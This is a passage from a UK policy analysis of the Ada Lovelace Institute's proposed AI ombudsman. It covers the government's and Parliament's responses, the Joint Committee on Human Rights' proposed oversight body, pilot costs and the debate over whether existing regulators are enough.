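Box 7 calls for an ombudsman that represents the individual. This conflicts with the impartiality usually expected of ombudsmen, but the wording may reflect loose usage in the field. Public Finance's *Could public sector ombudsman services prevent systemic public sector failures?* describes ombudsmen as acting as a "representative" or "agent", then says that their work rests on a single impartial question, whether someone has failed this person. Pi and Proctor, who support the proposal, also regard ombudsmen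 as impartial.

There is still a case for an advocate, because the employer has the records, the supplier's support line and perhaps a lawyer, while the worker has only a rota to go on. Even in finance, where the ombudsman is free and people don't need a representative, professional representatives take up to 30% of an award. Respondents to the government's consultation also warned that firms understand the FCA's rules better than their customers do. An advocate could help a worker frame the complaint, challenge a vague reply or find money for a test case, and could start without statutory powers.

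An advocate can only ask the employer for evidence, and the employer can refuse. An adjudicator can reduce the worker's disadvantage by gathering evidence itself, without taking the worker's side. Employers are also more likely to accept a decision against them from a body that sometimes finds in their favour.

England already separates the two roles for NHS complaints. Councils fund free, independent advocates who help patients complain, and the Public Service Ombudsman decides the cases that remain unresolved. The same arrangement would suit AI, with a grant to unions or advice charities for advocacy and an impartial ombudsman to decide cases. It would require two organisations and at least one handover, but neither organisation would have to both advocate and decide. An impartial ombudsman can still defend a decision after making it. In the pension litigation, the Ombudsman has made submissions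 to the court defending her report.

### Would anyone complain?

In February 2026 the Financial Ombudsman Service said it was receiving very few complaints about firms' use of AI, even though it cited a Bank of England and FCA survey in which about three-quarters of UK firms were using AI. One explanation is that most of these uses do customers little harm, perhaps because firms use AI mainly for internal work or correct its mistakes before customers notice.

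The other explanation is that customers, like the mortgage applicant, cannot tell that AI was involved. Pi and Proctor describe how Pittsburgh began using a predictive policing algorithm in February 2017, but the public learned of it only in October 2018. During those 20 months, nobody could have judged from the number of complaints about the algorithm whether it was harmful.

We therefore can't tell from the low number whether AI is causing much harm in finance, but it suggests that a body waiting for people to report "AI complaints" would have little to do at first. The Financial Ombudsman Service could test the two explanations cheaply by randomly sampling lending and insurance complaints and asking each firm whether AI contributed to the outcome. A pilot AI ombudsman should do something similar with disputes about shifts or recruitment.

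Complaints written with AI are already a larger problem for the service than complaints about AI. The service estimated from a small early sample that AI had contributed to up to 35% of responses to its initial assessments. AI can help people who struggle to express themselves in writing, but some submissions cite laws and past decisions that do not exist. Professional representatives have sent replies of about 200 pages to provisional decisions of six to eight pages. Staff have to check the claims in these submissions, and heavy use of AI has made some parties less willing to settle.

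Public ombudsmen are busier too. The Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman considered over 43,000 complaints in a year, up more than 14%, according to National Health Executive. The Ethics and Integrity Commission attributes part of the rise in ombudsmen's cases to AI. A new service would need a simple form and perhaps a page limit from the start.

### What a pilot might cost

The Financial Ombudsman Service charged firms £650 for most cases in 2024–25. As an illustration, a one-year pilot that investigated 1,000 complaints at that price would cost £650,000. The true cost would be higher because an annual levy also funds the service, and a new body would have to recruit staff, set up its systems and obtain technical evidence. If each case cost twice as much, the pilot would need £1.3 million.

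That is consistent with the Institute's description of a "relatively modest investment", but the description might not fit a permanent national service. With a tenth of the Financial Ombudsman Service's caseload, or about 30,600 complaints a year, such a service would cost roughly £40 million annually at the same £1,300 per case.

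## How government and Parliament have responded

Ministers appear to have neither accepted nor rejected an AI ombudsman. In February 2024 the government recorded that some people had suggested one, but its reply did not take up the idea. Ministers have since turned down a data protection ombudsman, a narrower proposal, and defended the existing routes to redress. In September 2026 a committee of MPs and peers proposed a new AI regulator that would also hear the public's concerns, and ministers missed the deadline for replying.

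### The 2024 consultation response

Ministers received 409 written responses to the consultation on their March 2023 white paper, from businesses, charities, regulators, researchers and members of the public, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *AI regulation* (2023). Officials also heard from 364 people at round tables, workshops and meetings.

In February 2024, the UK Government reported that most respondents thought the existing routes to redress for AI harms were inadequate. Respondents said that people find it difficult to identify harm from AI and that the cost of going to court often stops them seeking redress. Many wanted the government to clarify legal rights and responsibilities, often through guidance from regulators. Some wanted "a central, cross-sector redress mechanism such as a dedicated AI ombudsman".

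The government did not say how many people "some" meant, or whether the Ada Lovelace Institute was among them. An annex on the same answers gives different examples of a central mechanism: an AI regulator, an oversight body, a coordination function or a lead regulator. A coordination function would do very little for a person with a complaint. The consultation is therefore weak evidence that respondents wanted an ombudsman, though it is good evidence that they were unhappy with redress.

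Ministers replied on redress in a single paragraph, which did not mention the ombudsman. They said regulators were already applying the contestability and redress principle within their remits, including by clarifying existing routes. They accepted that redress depends partly on who in the supply chain is liable for a harm, and said their continuing work on liability would look at which redress mechanisms exist. As a first step, they were considering binding requirements for developers of the most capable general-purpose AI systems. These would probably not have covered an employer's shift-management software.

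The government's plans for 2024 included no ombudsman or other new complaints service. Ministers planned to launch the AI and Digital Hub, the pilot advice service for innovators that the Institute had contrasted with the lack of help for citizens. They also promised £10 million to build regulators' AI skills, new guidance on AI in recruitment, and a continuing review of gaps in regulators' powers and remits. The most useful measure for a benefits claimant was probably a requirement for central government departments to use the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, under which public bodies publish information about the algorithmic tools they use in decisions.

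### Labour's AI bill and the data protection ombudsman

Labour took office in July 2024. In the King's Speech that month, which sets out the government's planned laws, it promised to seek legislation on the developers of the most powerful AI models. More than two years later, no such bill had appeared (Rijo, 2026, *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*).

The bill might have done little for redress anyway. In October 2025 the Institute's Michael Birtwistle told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that the government had described the bill's scope as "tomorrow's models, not today's". He expected it to be too narrow to deal with the effects of recent systems such as ChatGPT. It would have been even less likely to cover the software that sets workers' shifts.

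Ministers came closest to answering the ombudsman question in December 2025, in reply to a parliamentary question about the merits of a UK Data Protection Ombudsman. Ian Murray (2025), in *Data Protection*, then a technology minister, said there were "no current plans to consider" one. He gave several reasons:

- The ICO already has a legal duty to investigate data protection complaints "to the extent appropriate".
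- The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 would make organisations respond to complaints themselves, so fewer would reach the ICO prematurely.
- The ICO had just consulted on how it decides how far to investigate each complaint.
- People unhappy with the ICO's service could go to the Parliamentary Ombudsman.

These are fair reasons for waiting, since a new body would have arrived in the middle of a reform, but they are less convincing as reasons never to create one. The ICO cannot award compensation, and Murray acknowledged that the Parliamentary Ombudsman route does not cover disagreements with the ICO's interpretation of the law. The new duty on organisations began only in June 2026, so ministers will soon have some evidence of how well it works.

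Murray was also answering a question about a body with a narrower remit than the Institute's proposed ombudsman. An AI ombudsman could hear a complaint that a shift system is unfair even if the employer has handled personal data lawfully. Murray's answer suggests how ministers might respond to the Institute's proposal, but he did not reject that proposal.

### The minister's defence of existing routes

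Kanishka Narayan, the minister responsible for AI, gave evidence to the Joint Committee on Human Rights on 25 February 2026 (*Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, 2026). Lord Murray of Blidworth, a Conservative peer, asked him whether the UK's arrangements for redress were sufficient under the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, a treaty the UK has signed but not ratified.

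Narayan said that, broadly speaking, redress was available across the regimes that apply to AI. He mentioned compensation through the courts, complaints to the ICO, claims under employment law, and reports of harmful online content, where Ofcom can take up problems with a platform's systems. He said he had not gone through every type of harm and that some routes worked much better than others "from a capacity and efficiency point of view".

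Narayan was speaking about redress in general, and nobody at the hearing mentioned an ombudsman. He also left out the Financial Ombudsman Service, which provides the best route in AWO's three cases. Two of the routes he mentioned lead to a court or tribunal, where the worker in those cases already has the most difficulty.

Lord Murray then asked whether the existing routes could cope if AI caused harm on a massive scale. Narayan said he worried that automation would move faster "on the offender side" than among those trying to stop the harm. He pointed to a new fund to help regulators build their AI capability and called the question "an ongoing area of concern".

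Near the end of the session, Lord Murray asked how people could complain if an organisation failed to provide the new safeguards for automated decisions, which had taken effect 20 days earlier. Narayan, the AI minister, said the subject was outside his area and promised to reply in writing. A rejected job applicant is unlikely to find the answer easily if the minister needed to consult officials about it.

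### The Joint Committee's oversight body

The Joint Committee on Human Rights published its report on 14 September 2026, after ten evidence sessions and more than 70 written submissions. By then there was a new prime minister, and Narayan had become a more senior AI minister who attends cabinet. The committee found the law "patchy and confused", with no single body coordinating the regulation of AI. It concluded that these gaps would leave some people harmed by AI unable to get redress.

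The main recommendations of the Joint Committee on Human Rights were a dedicated AI Bill and a single, independent statutory oversight body. The table compares the Institute's proposed ombudsman with this body, using the functions given in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), the committee's summary of its report.

| Function | Institute's ombudsman | Committee's oversight body |
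|---|---|---|
| Single contact for the public | Yes | Yes, for concerns about the use of AI |
| Helping to resolve a person's complaint | Yes, by advice or adjudication | Not listed |
| Directing people to the right regulator | Yes | Not listed, but a likely part of being the central contact |
| Gathering evidence of harm | Yes, from complaints | Yes, by monitoring harms and risks |
| Setting rules | No | Yes, through codes of practice and transparency requirements |
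| Punishing wrongdoing | No | Yes |
| Legal basis | Undecided | Statute |

Both bodies would collect evidence of harm and give the public one place to go. But the committee's summary does not say that the oversight body would decide individual complaints or award compensation. It would be much closer to the backstop regulator in the Institute's fifth recommendation than to the ombudsman in its fourth.

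The worker who loses half their hours could report the shift software to the oversight body. It might investigate the employer, impose a penalty or, by Rijo's account of the proposed powers, take the system off the market. That could protect other workers, which an ombudsman's decision on one complaint would not. But the worker might still have to go to a tribunal to recover the lost pay. The ICO already handles data protection in much the same way, so a new regulator could easily repeat the ICO's weakness on redress unless Parliament gave it a separate complaints service.

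Some of the committee's other recommendations might help people more directly. One would require organisations to say when and how they use AI systems that can significantly affect people, which would help the mortgage applicant find out about the biometric analysis. The committee also said that the mere presence of a "human in the loop" should not count as meaningful human involvement. Under that rule, an employer could not avoid the safeguards for automated decisions by having a manager approve every rota without looking at it.

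### The overdue reply

On 23 September Narayan (2026) wrote to Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, about the government's approach to AI regulation. He said ministers were examining how existing institutions needed to respond and "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration". The letter is mainly about safety and security and does not mention redress, so it is not evidence of interest in an ombudsman.

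The government's reply to the Joint Committee was due by 14 November. It had not arrived three days later, when campaigners and academics complained to the prime minister in a letter published as the Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026). The group posted the letter on 1 December with the complaint unchanged, which suggests there was still no reply, though the group may not have updated the text. Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* also says the deadline passed "with no commitments".

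The letter calls for an AI Bill that creates an independent oversight body with enough power and money to ensure accountability. It also calls for legal duties throughout the AI supply chain, bans on some technologies, ratification of the Council of Europe convention and no exemptions that weaken people's rights. The signatories refer to the right to an effective remedy but do not ask for an ombudsman or any other service to decide complaints.

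A second committee, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, raised redress on 18 November. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists inadequate liability and redress among ten critical gaps in the UK's framework for AI safety. It suggests a digital rights framework with "protections and remedies", but its summary does not say who would provide the remedies. Most of the other gaps, such as the lack of any power to halt a model's release, concern the most advanced models.

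### What the Institute has asked for since 2023

The Institute had an opportunity to repeat its proposal in October 2025, when the Joint Committee on Human Rights asked Birtwistle what it should recommend to the government. He instead suggested managing risk "upstream", among the companies that build AI, through standards, requirements before release and powers to remove products from the market. He also suggested giving existing regulators more money, wider remits and stronger powers.

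Birtwistle did not mention an ombudsman, even though he had told the same hearing that people found it very difficult to get redress. This suggests that the idea was not among the Institute's top two priorities, but the Institute may not have dropped it, since he chose to make only two recommendations. His second recommendation also fits the 2023 proposal, in which the ombudsman would rely on existing regulators.

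### Whether existing regulators are enough

For the government, Narayan told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that an organisation has the same legal responsibilities whether it uses AI or a simpler statistical method. The privacy regulator deals with harm to privacy, and the equality regulator with discrimination, whatever the technology. This helps complainants, who do not have to prove that AI was involved.

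Lord Murray asked Narayan about a DWP algorithm for detecting benefit fraud that had produced discriminatory results. Narayan could not remember whether it was an AI model or "just a linear regression model", a much older statistical technique. An AI ombudsman might have to settle that question before accepting a complaint, whereas the Parliamentary Ombudsman could investigate how the department had treated the claimant without settling it.

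Ministers also argue that existing regulators know their sectors best. Nearly all respondents who addressed this point in the 2023 consultation agreed that regulators should lead in applying the AI principles, but they said the government would need to improve regulators' capability. The government warned that binding rules made too soon could miss the real risks, go out of date or hold back useful innovation. It said it would change the regulatory structure if analysis showed this was necessary and effective.

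Narayan prefers fixing specific gaps as they appear to passing one large AI law. He said ministers had found that some chatbots might fall outside the Online Safety Act and had quickly sought powers to cover them. He also pointed to the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models before release. The regulators who gave evidence to the committee broadly supported keeping the existing structure. They preferred a coordinating body to a single "super-regulator", according to Computer Weekly, though they have an interest in keeping their own remits.

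The critics reply that nobody has checked the whole system for gaps. Dame Chi Onwurah, a Labour MP, reminded Narayan that a Commons committee had asked for a regulatory gap analysis in 2023. He said he had not seen "a single look" across AI, and could not say whether regulators outside his department had reviewed their own areas. Regulators had told the 2023 consultation that some emerging AI risks did not clearly fall within any existing remit.

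They also say that regulators act too late and often against the wrong organisation. None of the three regulators that gave evidence can refuse approval for a new AI product, and Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, contrasted this with the approval of medicines. The AI Security Institute has no statutory powers and depends on developers' cooperation. The Joint Committee on Human Rights added that large developers can pass liability to the organisations that use their systems, and that these organisations are often less able to find or prevent the harm.

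The government also needs to hear about harm if it is to fix gaps one by one. Lord Murray said the government learned of the discrimination in the DWP's fraud algorithm only because campaigners challenged it. Narayan said ministers learn of problems through regular reviews and conversations with the public and civil society groups. A complaints service would give ministers another source, which is partly why the Institute proposed an ombudsman.

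The government's arguments are stronger against a new AI regulator than against an ombudsman. Sector regulators may well be best placed to write and enforce AI rules in their fields, but most do not decide what an individual is owed. Finance has both a specialist regulator and an ombudsman, so a government that prefers existing regulators could still create a complaints service for workers.
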